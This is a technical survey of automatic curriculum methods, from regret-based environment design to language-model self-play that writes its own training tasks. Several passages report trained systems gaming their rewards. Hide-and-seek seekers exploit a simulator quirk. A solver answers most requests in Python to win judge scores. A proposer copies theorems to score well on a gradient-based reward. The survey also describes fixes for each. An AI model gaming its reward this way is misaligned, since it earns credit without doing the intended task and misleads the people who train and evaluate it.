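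Suppose one policy has regrets of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 on three tasks, and another has 0.3 on each. The first has lower average regret, but minimax regret selects the second because its highest regret is 0.3 rather than 0.5.

If some policy succeeds on every solvable task, a minimax-regret policy does too, provided that the gap between the lowest reward for success and the highest reward for failure is larger than the range of rewards within either group.

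The proof doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and training sometimes seems to move away from one. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) used PAIRED to train a simulated racing car. The generator found simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the tracks got simpler as training went on. The protagonist learned to drive in ways that did poorly even on easy tracks, and agents trained on random tracks drove better.

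### Storing and editing levels

A curriculum can get harder without a trained generator. In Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel's *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), a simulator produces random levels, each an environment such as a particular maze. The algorithm stores the levels, scores them, and selects which to replay.

The score measures how badly the agent predicted its own reward. On a mastered level the agent expects to succeed and does, and on a hopeless one it expects to fail and does. Its predictions are worst on levels it has only begun to solve. The chance of replaying a level is

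P = (1 − ρ) · P_score + ρ · P_stale,

where P_score favours high scores and P_stale favours levels the agent has not played for a long time, because their scores are out of date. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with random levels, the researchers set ρ to 0.1 and gave the level ranked r a weight of r⁻¹⁰. The top level therefore gets about 99.9 percent of the choices based on score.

Agents trained this way scored 28 percent higher on new Procgen levels than agents that practised all levels equally. On a family of obstructed mazes, the algorithm shifted practice towards harder levels without any information about difficulty, though in one run it took about 4,000 updates to begin. Agents trained with it on 6,000 mazes outperformed agents that practised equally across the full set of roughly 4 billion.

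Prediction error, like a medium success rate, favours tasks decided by chance. The 2021 paper by Jiang and colleagues replaced prediction error with two estimates of regret. MaxMC is the best score the agent has achieved on the level minus the score it now predicts. Positive value loss averages the prediction errors but counts only the moments when the agent did better than predicted.

That paper also stopped the agent from learning on new random levels, which were now used only to find candidates for the store. This change provides the equilibrium guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a tenth of training uses random levels, the agent's worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the best possible value by up to 0.2. With no training on random levels, the excess is zero. In the maze tests, the revised algorithm did better after 250 million steps than PAIRED did after 3 billion.

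Random search becomes inefficient as the agent improves, because fewer random levels are usefully hard. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, therefore edit levels that already have high regret. Their algorithm, ACCEL, starts from empty rooms. After the agent trains on a stored maze, ACCEL adds or removes a few blocks, tests the agent on the new maze, and keeps that maze if its estimated regret is high. This works if small edits change regret only slightly.

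On mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than any in training, ACCEL's agents reached the goal 53 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for agents trained by replaying random levels. The researchers also trained two-legged walkers on obstacle courses, and the table shows how often the walkers finished each kind of test course. ALP-GMM, described earlier, chooses courses by learning progress.

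| Test course | ACCEL | Prioritized Level Replay | ALP-GMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 44% | 4% | 7% |
| Gaps | 61% | 20% | 58% |
| Rough ground | 73% | 23% | 13% |
| Stairs, absent from training | 12% | 2% | 1% |
| All obstacles at extreme settings | 12% | 1% | 2% |

The share of extremely hard courses in ACCEL's store grew throughout training, although the algorithm has no term for difficulty or novelty. The agent still failed most of these courses in the final test.

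### Regret that cannot fall

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed how a perfect regret-driven generator can stop a learner from improving. Suppose some levels are T-shaped corridors with the goal at one end of the crossbar, and the agent cannot see which end. It gets a reward of 1 for turning the right way and −1 for turning the wrong way. It can only guess, so it averages 0 at best, while a policy that always turned the right way on that level would get 1. Regret on these levels therefore stays at 1 however long the agent trains. If ordinary mazes give a reward of at most 0.9, their regret cannot exceed 0.9, and the generator ends up proposing only T-shaped corridors. The agent then satisfies the minimax-regret criterion even if it cannot solve an ordinary maze.

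A game with 64 levers shows how much this can harm learning. The right lever earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The agent can see which lever is right on some levels but not on others, where the rewards and penalties are ten times larger. Guessing on a hidden level loses about 9.7 points on average, so the agent's regret is about 19.7, whereas regret on a visible level never exceeds 2. An agent trained by regret-based replay practised almost entirely on hidden levels. It then failed on the visible ones too, where it only had to pull the lever it was shown.

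Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, trains in stages. After the first stage, it fixes the agent's behaviour in the situations the agent has met, excludes levels that look the same to the agent, and searches the rest for the highest regret. In the lever game, the agent then chose correctly on every visible level and still guessed on the hidden ones. ReMiDi needs to know which observation sequences a level can produce, which is often impractical. Beukman and colleagues also say that this kind of stagnation was not a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could often solve every level and partly because practical regret estimates are so inaccurate.

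### Scores that track success

Those inaccurate estimates also direct much of the training to levels with little left to teach. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) used MaxMC scores to train an agent to drive a simulated robot around obstacles. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved, and checked which ones the scores favoured. MaxMC scores did not correlate with how much the agent could still learn from a level, but correlated slightly with its success rate. Positive value loss did a little better, but it also gave high scores to many levels the agent had already mastered.

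Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot's predictions are the cause. Because the robot sees only its immediate surroundings, it may predict a score of 0.6 on a level where it always gets 0.9. The MaxMC estimate of regret is then 0.3, even though the robot has mastered the level. On a level the robot has never solved, its best past score is 0, so the estimate is close to zero or negative.

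They proposed a simpler score, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The same quantity determines the size of policy-gradient updates (see the section on medium difficulty). It can also be read as the chance of a useful success, p, multiplied by the room for improvement, 1 − p. Their algorithm tests the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and draws half of the training levels from these for the next 50 updates.

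In all four test environments, agents trained this way did better on their own worst levels than agents trained with the regret-based methods did on theirs. In single-robot navigation, average performance across all levels was about the same for every method, so the gain was in robustness. An exact regret score matched this method on the same navigation task when the pool contained only levels known to be solvable, so regret seems sound as a criterion. But exact regret worked poorly once other levels were included, because the score, 1 − p, does not separate unsolvable levels from hard ones.

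Rutherford and colleagues restrict the p(1 − p) score to tasks that end in success or failure and contain no randomness.

### Frontier Learning and the current state

Prioritized Level Replay remains in use despite these criticisms. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses it with a score based on prediction error. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it to choose stored levels and still describes positive value loss and MaxMC as the typical scores. Some recent systems use learning progress instead. *ActiveSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate which recurring failure of a software agent is most worth fixing next. On two benchmarks, this raised the agent's success rate by 4.4 and 7.5 percentage points compared with a fixed order of practice.

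*Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) applies regret and mutation to training language models on reasoning problems. A program writes the problems and checks the answers. In the DICE task, for instance, the model has to compute the exact probability of an outcome when several dice are rolled, and a level specifies the number of dice and the number of faces on each.

The model makes n attempts at each problem. The problem's regret score is 1 minus the success rate if at least one attempt succeeds, and 0 otherwise. A single success proves that the problem is solvable, so no second solver is needed. The table compares the average of this score, for n = 8, with true regret and with p(1 − p).

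| Success rate p | True regret | p(1 − p) | Frontier Learning's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, solvable | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

True regret is highest on solvable problems that the model always fails. Neither practical score can distinguish these from impossible problems, because the model has so far failed every attempt at both. Frontier Learning's score peaks at a success rate of about 26 percent, so it favours harder problems than p(1 − p) does. With more attempts per problem, the peak moves towards still harder ones.

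The algorithm keeps a store of levels and picks mostly those with high regret. It often changes one setting of a chosen level at random, for example by adding a die, and sometimes replaces the level with a random one. When the store is full, each new level pushes out the one with the lowest priority. The changes favor neither harder nor easier levels, but difficulty rises because regret on easy levels falls as the model masters them.

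After 500 training steps on DICE, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 71.8 percent of the test problems correctly, compared with 33.3 percent for the best rival method. Faro and colleagues also tested versions of their method with parts removed.

| Method | Accuracy on DICE |
|---|---|
| Random levels | 23.4% |
| Regret score, fixed pool of levels | 31.2% |
| Best rival, fixed pool of levels | 33.3% |
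| Regret score and random new levels | 33.5% |
| Mutation without the regret score | 47.1% |
| Regret score and mutation | 62.5% |
| Full Frontier Learning | 71.8% |

The regret score made almost no difference on a fixed pool. Mutation accounts for most of the gain, and it worked much better when it started from levels with high regret. The competing methods improved for the first 100 to 200 steps and then levelled off, while Frontier Learning kept improving. It solved 72.6 percent of the hard problems and 20.7 percent of the hardest group, where the standard competing methods stayed below 5.5 percent. The test levels were fixed in advance and kept out of training, so changes in test difficulty cannot explain the gain.

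The advantage was smaller in short runs. After 200 steps, Frontier Learning scored 50.9 percent on an arithmetic puzzle and 45.2 percent on a box-pushing puzzle, compared with 44.7 and 41.1 percent for the best rival.

### Escalation without a fixed yardstick

Calculating regret requires the best achievable score, or an estimate of it. In coevolution, tasks and learners change together, and each is judged against the current state of the other. As in the regulator model, the win rate can stay constant while learners steadily improve. But beating the previous opponent does not prove improvement. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can keep beating the opponent's last move by cycling from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. A better test is to save earlier opponents and check whether the current player beats all of them.

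*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) pairs each obstacle course with its own walking agent. POET creates new courses by randomly changing existing ones, and adds a new course to the population only if a walker's score on it lies between 50 and 300. This range serves the same purpose as Goal GAN's limits on the success rate, but someone has to choose it by hand for each environment.

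POET also tests walkers on each other's courses and replaces the resident walker with any that does better. A gait learned on stumps may be a better starting point for a course with gaps than the gait that evolved there. Wang and colleagues describe such solutions as stepping stones to harder problems. Parker-Holder and colleagues, comparing the two systems, noted that POET could not produce extremely hard courses without these transfers, and that its novelty bonus pushes the obstacle settings towards high values. The rise in difficulty therefore comes partly from the bonus as well as from the walkers' success, though a harder course can enter only when some walker copes with it.

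Parker-Holder and colleagues rebuilt six courses that POET's specialist walkers had solved and tested ACCEL's generalist agents on them. Nine of the ten training runs produced an agent that solved at least one course at least once in 100 trials, but success rates were low.

*Enhanced POET* (2020) aims for a process that produces and solves ever more diverse and complex challenges without bound, given enough computation. The paper measures progress by counting the new environments that passed the admission test and that some agent later solved. The count's growth slowed in the original POET, whose courses had only a few obstacle settings, but the count kept rising in the enhanced version, where a small neural network generates the terrain. The count needs no fixed scale of difficulty, but a thousand new courses of equal difficulty would raise it as much as a thousand increasingly hard ones,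 so it is better evidence of growing scope than of growing difficulty.

Competition between agents can create a curriculum even if nobody generates tasks. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiments, by Bowen Baker and colleagues, simulated hiders earned points for staying out of sight and seekers earned points for finding them. The seekers first learned to chase, and the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers then used ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place. Next, the seekers climbed onto loose boxes and rode them to the shelter, exploiting a quirk of the simulator. Finally, the hiders learned to lock every box before building.

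The hiders are rewarded when the seekers fail, the same reward that leads a minimax adversary to set impossible tasks. It works here because the hiders start out unskilled and can use only the objects in the arena. But the seekers did not overcome the hiders' final defence, so the reward may eventually have led to an impossible task.

DeepMind's XLand (2021) generated multiplayer tasks that varied in terrain, objects, opponents and goals, and kept only those on which the current agent did neither too well nor too badly. Scores on such different games are not comparable, so the researchers scaled each result against those of other trained agents, and this scale changes whenever a stronger agent appears.

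DeepMind used a later version of XLand to train AdA (2023), an agent that adapts to unfamiliar tasks within a few attempts. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) lists an automatic curriculum among the techniques that contributed to AdA's abilities. Beukman and colleagues cite AdA as evidence that training on high-regret levels helps agents with unfamiliar tasks. However, Rutherford and colleagues' p(1 − p) score did better than Prioritized Level Replay on a small grid-world version of XLand.

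### Where the rise ends

In a regret-driven system, escalation stops if training reaches equilibrium. If one policy can perform optimally on every level, regret falls to zero everywhere, and the generator gains nothing by proposing harder levels. If hidden information rules out such a policy, some regret remains, but the mix of proposed levels stops changing.

These results assume a finite set of levels. If mazes could be any size, a solver with limited memory would always fail on some larger maze that another solver could manage. Some regret would always remain, and the generator could always propose a harder maze.

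Tasks can stop getting harder much sooner if the search is poor. If only one random level in 10,000 suits the current learner, a sample of 5,000 has about a 39 percent chance of containing one. Mutation helps because it searches near levels that already work. Frontier Learning can still produce only the levels that its program's settings allow, and it does not apply to tasks that no program can generate.

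Coevolution has no such built-in stopping point. POET keeps adding courses as long as new ones pass the admission test, and rivals keep adapting as long as either side can find a better response. The simulator may still stop them, since an arena with a few boxes and ramps allows only a limited number of strategies. Enhanced POET removed one limit by generating richer terrain, but its walker kept the same body, so some walls remain too high for it to cross however long it trains.

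## Language models that write their own tasks

Frontier Learning's program can add another die to a problem, but it cannot produce a kind of problem it wasn't programmed to make. A language model can write new programs, exam questions or jobs for a software agent, so its goal space has no obvious limit. The hard part is checking these tasks, because each one needs a correct answer that often nobody has worked out.

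### One cycle of Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having the model write its tasks as Python programs, which a computer can run. One language model acts as both proposer and solver. A task consists of a program, an input, and the program's output for that input. The system hides one of the three, and the solver has to supply it.

Suppose the output is hidden. The model receives a prompt containing some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write a different one. It writes a program that adds up the three largest numbers in a list, with [4, 9, 1, 7] as the input. The system runs the program twice in Python and rejects the task if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses certain risky packages, or gives different results on the two runs. The last check keeps out most tasks that depend on chance. This program returns 20 both times,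 so the correct answer is 20.

The model then attempts the task several times, seeing the program and the input but not the output. An answer of 20 earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses half a point, and an answer in the wrong format loses a full point. If the input is hidden instead, any list that makes the program return 20 is correct. If the program is hidden, the solver sees a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and the program it writes must also work on the other half.

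The proposer's reward depends on r, the share of attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − r if r is above 0 and below 1, and otherwise 0.

If the solver attempts a task eight times, the proposer earns 0.875 for one success, 0.5 for four and 0.125 for seven. It earns nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. The reward is therefore higher for harder tasks, peaking when the solver succeeds only once.

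Luck softens this. A task that the solver can do 5 percent of the time will produce no success at all in about two thirds of batches of eight. Averaged over such luck, a task with a true success rate of p earns

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

for n attempts. This is Frontier Learning's score, which peaks at a success rate of 26 percent with eight attempts. With 64 attempts the peak would move to about 6 percent.

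At the end of the cycle, training updates the model's weights for both roles at once. The system stores every valid task, regardless of its reward, and takes examples for later prompts from this store. The store began with a single program, which returned its input unchanged, and the untrained model used it to write the first batch of tasks.

### Other rewards for the proposer

R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains two copies of a model: a proposer that writes mathematics questions in ordinary language and a solver that answers them. No program can check such questions, so R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposer's reward as min(a, 1 − a), where a is the share of answers that match the most common one. The reward is highest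 when half of the answers match, and zero if a falls outside a middle range.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, trained one language model to write tool-use tasks for another. Their reward is

exp(−β(p − 0.5)²),

where p is the success rate over a batch of variations on a task and β sets how quickly the reward falls away from one half. Batches with a success rate more than 0.1 from the target play no part in training the task writer.

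Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) started from a simpler rule in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, setting the proposer's reward to the negative of the solver's average score.

The table compares the four rewards for eight attempts. The assumptions are that a success scores 1 and a failure 0, that β is 10, and that R-Zero's middle range runs from 0.3 to 0.7. For R-Zero, a success is an answer that matches the most common one, so at least one attempt always succeeds.

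| Successes | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | GenEnv | Language Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.86 | −0.375 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | −1 |

Only Language Self-Play gives the proposer its highest reward for tasks the solver always fails. The same reward led the minimax adversary to wall off the goal in its mazes, and Kuba and colleagues' sample tasks also tend toward the impossible. After 500 rounds of training, the proposer's task was a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000 rounds, it was a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on one scuba tank of air, and after 1,500, a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. The solver's replies to both requests included a warning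 that they might be impossible.

### How much the models improved

Zhao and colleagues compared their 7-billion-parameter model with others of the same size that had trained on problems collected by people. All came from the Qwen2.5 family, though not all from the same version. The scores are average percentages over three coding tests and six mathematics tests.

| Model | Collected problems | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
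|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Best rival on coding | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Best rival on mathematics | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
| Best rival on average | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

Absolute Zero led on the average because it did well in both subjects. In mathematics, which it had never practised, it gained 15 points but stayed behind models that had trained on mathematics. Larger models gained more, with average improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points.

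The difficulty reward accounts for little of this. When Zhao and colleagues trained the solver but gave the proposer no reward, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. Removing the earlier tasks from the proposer's prompt lowered the average more, to 43.8, probably because the tasks became less varied. *CompassPlay* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which Absolute Zero's reward raised coding accuracy from 55.0 to 56.9 percent but left mathematics at about 48 percent. The version without a proposer reward had only one run.

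In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) moved the peak of the reward for Absolute Zero's proposer to a 50 percent solver success rate, and final accuracy fell by 2 percent.

GenEnv gives stronger evidence for aiming at a target difficulty. Its agent's average over five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 53.6, and its success rate on text-based household tasks rose from 14.2 to 54.5 percent. The most informative comparison is with a version whose task writer produced new tasks every round but received no training, which GenEnv outperformed by 12.3 percent. GenEnv also slightly outperformed training on 3.3 times as much data that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, had written in advance.

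Language Self-Play performed about as well as reinforcement learning on a standard set of prompts. A judge model rated the self-play model's answers better than the starting model's 40.6 percent of the time, compared with 40.9 percent for the model trained on the standard prompts. Ties are common, so the starting model would win a third of the time against itself.

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) compares Absolute Zero and R-Zero on the same starting model. Average scores across seven mathematics tests were 40.3 for the model before training, 45.9 after training with Absolute Zero and 49.9 after training with R-Zero. Because R-Zero trains on mathematics and Absolute Zero trains on code, the gap between them is weak evidence about the effect of their rewards.

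### Agents that choose tasks in a world

Checking whether a task worked is easier in a simulated world or a piece of software, which can show the result. The best-known early example is Voyager, an agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023 to play the video game Minecraft. The language model GPT-4 received a description of the agent's surroundings, its possessions, and the tasks it had completed or failed, and then proposed the next task. GPT-4 was instructed to discover as many diverse things as possible without attempting anything too hard. It also wrote the code to carry out each task and judged the result. Voyager stored working code in a library for later use.

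GPT-4's weights stayed fixed during the game. Voyager improved because its library and possessions grew, so goals can escalate without further training of the model. Minecraft also has a fixed order of difficulty, since a player needs wooden tools to get stone, stone tools to get iron and iron tools to get diamonds. Voyager advanced through these stages and found 3.3 times as many different items as the best earlier agent. With a random curriculum, it found 93 percent fewer items than with its own. Still, GPT-4's training data probably included many guides to Minecraft, so it may have learned the order of the steps before the game.

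Agents that operate ordinary software can choose tasks in a similar way. WebRL (2024), by Zehan Qi and colleagues, writes new website tasks as variations on those the agent has failed. As the agent masters the easy tasks, it stops failing them, so the new tasks are based on harder ones. The method raised a Llama model's success rate on a set of website tasks from 4.8 to 42.4 percent. SEAgent (2025), by Zeyi Sun and colleagues, explores unfamiliar programs and writes harder tasks as the agent learns to use them. Its success rate across five programs rose from 11.3 to 34.5 percent.

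The designers of all three systems supplied a broad purpose, such as discovering things or learning a program. In 2026, researchers at MIT instead placed 13 agents on a virtual island without giving them any goals. This free play can show whether agents set themselves goals unprompted, but an increase in the amount or variety of their activity would not by itself be escalation.

### Do the tasks really get harder?

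Chae and colleagues measured this directly for Absolute Zero. They collected 800 tasks from different points in the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. Each task asked the solver to predict a program's output. The trained model and the original model each attempted every task eight times. The later tasks were harder and led to longer answers. Because the original model never changes, its success rate provides a fixed measure of difficulty, like the saved early copy suggested earlier for measuring escalation.

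The measurement shows a rise but doesn't establish what caused it. The proposer shares its weights with a solver that is getting better at reading code, and it is always prompted to write something different from earlier tasks. Either could produce harder programs without the difficulty reward. The false-record test described earlier would distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence from GenEnv is weaker. Guo and colleagues used the length of the agent's answers as a stand-in for difficulty, and the average grew from 137 to 204 tokens (words or pieces of words) by the sixth round. But Zhao and colleagues found that answers lengthen during this kind of training anyway, by different amounts for different tasks, so the increase could mean only that the agent became wordier.

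GenEnv's success rate is more informative. It began at 14 percent, rose towards 50 and then stayed mostly between 40 and 60. The early rise may have happened because the tasks became easier or because the agent improved. If the agent kept improving after the rate levelled off, the tasks must have become harder, as in the regulator model.

In R-Zero, task difficulty seems not to have kept up with the solver's ability. Dineen and colleagues report that what they call mean difficulty rose between the first and second rounds, from 0.50 to 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for an 8-billion-parameter model. They compare these values with a ceiling of 0.7 on solver accuracy, so a higher value appears to mean that the solver found the questions easier. The questions may still have become harder on a fixed scale, but the proposer was no longer keeping them near the limit of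 the solver's ability.

### The shrinking range of questions

A proposer's questions can stay at the right difficulty and still be repetitive. Mishra sorted R-Zero's questions by meaning into 128 clusters defined from a collection of about 12,500 competition problems. The untrained model's questions fell into 89 clusters. After R-Zero's training, they fell into 65, and the share in the ten largest clusters rose from 61 to 80 percent. One cluster contained 951 questions, nearly all about finding the smallest number that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

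R-Zero penalizes repetition, but only by comparing the wording of questions within a single batch. A proposer can avoid the penalty by rephrasing a question or repeating it in a later batch.

Reinforcement learning encourages this narrowing because it makes rewarded outputs more likely to recur. Dineen and colleagues add that board games, unlike language, protect against it. The rules of Go define legal moves and who has won, so a player can remain a challenge only by playing well. A proposer that writes in ordinary language can settle on any template that splits the solver's answers, even one that is merely badly posed. A question such as "A train leaves at noon. When does it arrive?" could divide the answers forever, much as predicting a coin toss stays at medium difficulty.

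Mishra's remedy, called Prism, rewards questions from neglected clusters. If n is the number of recent questions in a question's cluster and m is the average over all clusters, the reward is

g · (1 + 5 · exp(−n/m)).

The factor g is highest when three quarters of the solver's answers agree, and it is zero when fewer than half or more than 90 percent do. The reward for a suitable question is 6 times g if it comes from an empty cluster, about 2.8 times g if it comes from an average cluster, and hardly more than g if it comes from a cluster with five times the average number of questions. Because the reward is a multiple of g, an unusual but unsuitable question earns nothing.

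Prism's questions covered 107 clusters, and it averaged 52.5 on the seven mathematics tests, compared with 49.9 for R-Zero. The bonus weight needed tuning. On one test, Prism scored 81.0 with a weight of 5, compared with 79.6 for R-Zero, but it scored below 79 with a weight of 1 or 8. The clusters come from problems that people wrote, so Prism does not rely on the model alone.

Dineen and colleagues used a blunter method, vocabulary dropout. For each batch, they blocked the proposer from using a random 15 or 25 percent of the tokens in its vocabulary, except those needed for formatting. If the usual opening of a frequently repeated question is blocked, the proposer has to write something else, and it cannot learn a fixed workaround because the blocked tokens change with each batch.

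The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests after five rounds.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| R-Zero's method | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| With 15 percent of tokens blocked | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| With 25 percent of tokens blocked | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The larger model had gained almost nothing from ordinary self-play, so the 4.4 extra points make up most of its improvement. The smaller model did worse with the heavier blocking, probably because it struggled to write sensible questions with so many tokens blocked. Two methods that slow the loss of randomness during training raised the larger model's score to about 41.5, so part of the gain doesn't depend on blocking tokens.

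### Rewards that a model can exploit

Variety can also disappear when a model finds an easy way to earn reward. In some of Kuba and colleagues' experiments, the game degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". Another model scored the solver's answers to determine its reward, and the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not they called for a program.

Their main protection was a quality score. A frozen copy of the original model awards up to seven points for things such as a clear request and a useful answer. Both players receive the points, so the proposer does worse if it writes requests that nobody could understand. The researchers found that with this score, training could go on more or less indefinitely. They also tested self-play with and without the score on a model that had already gone through ordinary reinforcement learning. Its win rate rose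 from 40.9 to 43.1 percent with the score and fell to 40.0 percent without it.

*CompassPlay* addresses a subtler weakness of difficulty rewards, which is that two equally hard tasks can differ greatly in what they teach. The method compares gradients. A task's gradient describes how each of the model's weights affects its error on that task, and therefore which small changes would reduce the error. If two tasks have gradients that point the same way, practice on one should help with the other. A small step of size η on a proposed task reduces the error on a set of reference problems by approximately

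η · (g · r),

where g is the gradient of the proposed task, r is the gradient of the reference problems, and g · r is their dot product. In effect this estimates learning progress before any practice has taken place. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so a task cannot score well just by having a large gradient.

Suppose a model solves each of two tasks in four out of eight attempts. Absolute Zero's reward is 0.5 for both. If the model had only two weights and the reference gradient were (3, 4), a task with gradient (6, 8) would have a cosine of 1 with the reference, and a task with gradient (4, −3) would have a cosine of 0. A reward based on the cosine would go only to the first task, even though the two are equally difficult.

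In experiments with Absolute Zero's programming tasks, the reference set consisted of 32 mathematics problems that neither the proposer nor the solver was given as tasks. Average accuracy rose from 56.9 to 58.4 percent on coding and from 47.7 to 50.4 percent on mathematics. Both averages cover three runs, and the mathematics scores varied between runs by about as much as the gain. The method also takes more computing time. When both methods had used 69 GPU-hours, it led by 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

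Measuring learning progress directly took far more compute. SOAR, a 2026 method by Shobhita Sundaram and colleagues, trains a copy of the solver on each group of proposed tasks and rewards the proposer for the improvement. In *CompassPlay*'s single run of SOAR, 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours, and the model finished below its starting accuracy. The run used a reimplementation with several changes, so it is better evidence of how much compute the approach needs than of how well it could work.

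The gradient reward also has a loophole. In a second set of experiments, the models wrote and proved mathematical theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference gradient came from that proof. A copy of the theorem matches that gradient best, so the proposer learned to copy it. By the 75th round, 96 percent of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed.

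Multiplying the reward by 1 − J, where J measures the overlap in wording with the original theorem, brought the share of copies below 0.5 percent. The solver then proved as many of the 3,323 target theorems in 93 rounds as it had in 150 with a difficulty reward, using 40 percent less computing time. By round 150 its total was only slightly higher, at 2,031 compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward. Rewarding novelty alone worked worse than the difficulty reward, so the reward had to favor usefulness as well as novelty. Each version was run only once.

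### Self-play that runs out of things to learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, offer one explanation for these plateaus. They list several systems that improved quickly and then stalled or declined, and argue that the tasks had stopped containing learnable information, meaning patterns that a learner with limited computing power can absorb and reuse. A list of zeros contains almost none because there is nothing left to find out, and a list of coin tosses contains none because no amount of study makes the next toss predictable. Multiplication problems contain a good deal until the learner can multiply, after which they contain very little.

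Their measure, epiplexity, comes from earlier work by Marc Finzi and colleagues. The researchers train a model on the data, add up its prediction errors on the first pass, and subtract the errors the trained model makes on the same data. If the errors on four items are 5, 4, 2 and 1 bits at first and 1 bit each after training, the measure is 12 − 4 = 8 bits. For coin tosses, the error is 1 bit per toss both before and after training, so the measure is 0. The subtraction removes pure noise in the same way as the correction in Bhaskara and Wang's curiosity reward.

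When Liu and colleagues applied this measure to a system modelled on Absolute Zero, the learnable information in its tasks rose and fell sharply from round to round instead of growing. Dineen and colleagues found that the same measure levelled off after the second round of R-Zero. Neither result contradicts the finding that Absolute Zero's tasks become harder, because a harder task doesn't always offer more to learn. For example, a solver that can already add has little new to learn from adding 40 numbers instead of 4.

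Liu and colleagues argue that a model can learn something new without outside input, even though every question and answer comes from the same trained weights, because its computing power is limited. For example, a model can easily multiply two large primes, present only the product as a problem, and then train itself to recover the factors. Although the model chose the factors itself, it still has to learn how to find them from the product. Absolute Zero works in a similar way when it runs a program forwards and has the solver work out the input from the output.

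Liu and colleagues require learnable information to increase from one round to the next. It is hard to dispute that each round must contain something learnable, but their stricter requirement needs more support, because a steady supply of learnable information would also keep a model learning. They describe their experiments as diagnostic, and they acknowledge that epiplexity is a new measure and that learnable patterns are not always useful.

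They recommend feeding the solver's improvements back into the proposer and the checker, increasing the model's size or compute as training proceeds, and letting the system look for outside material. SPICE, a method that writes questions about retrieved documents, gives some idea of how much outside material can help. In Mishra's comparison, it averaged 50.6, only slightly above R-Zero's 49.9, but on the 2025 edition of a hard competition it scored 19.1, about twice R-Zero's 9.6.

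The starting model may impose a separate limit. Chae and colleagues gave models multiple attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The self-play models did better than their starting models when given few attempts, but with many attempts the starting models caught up and moved slightly ahead, though the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. This suggests that training made good solutions more frequent without adding many new ones.

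Chae and colleagues also give a formal reason for this limit. Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that a model produces, so it cannot teach an answer to which the original model gives zero probability. But language models give almost every sequence of words at least a tiny probability. In practice, the limit therefore depends on how long training takes to find a rare solution, and a good sequence of tasks could make that solution more likely at each step. The experiments covered only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

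### Satisfied or broken down

R-Zero's test scores stop rising because its supply of tasks is faulty. At that point, its solver still fails most competition problems, and its proposer still earns rewards for questions about polynomials. The homeostatic arm, by contrast, stops charging because it has reached its goal of bringing its battery to the set-point.

None of the four proposer rewards defines a sufficient level of skill. If Absolute Zero's solver learned to answer every task the proposer could write, every proposal would earn 0, but the proposer could still earn more by finding a harder, solvable task.

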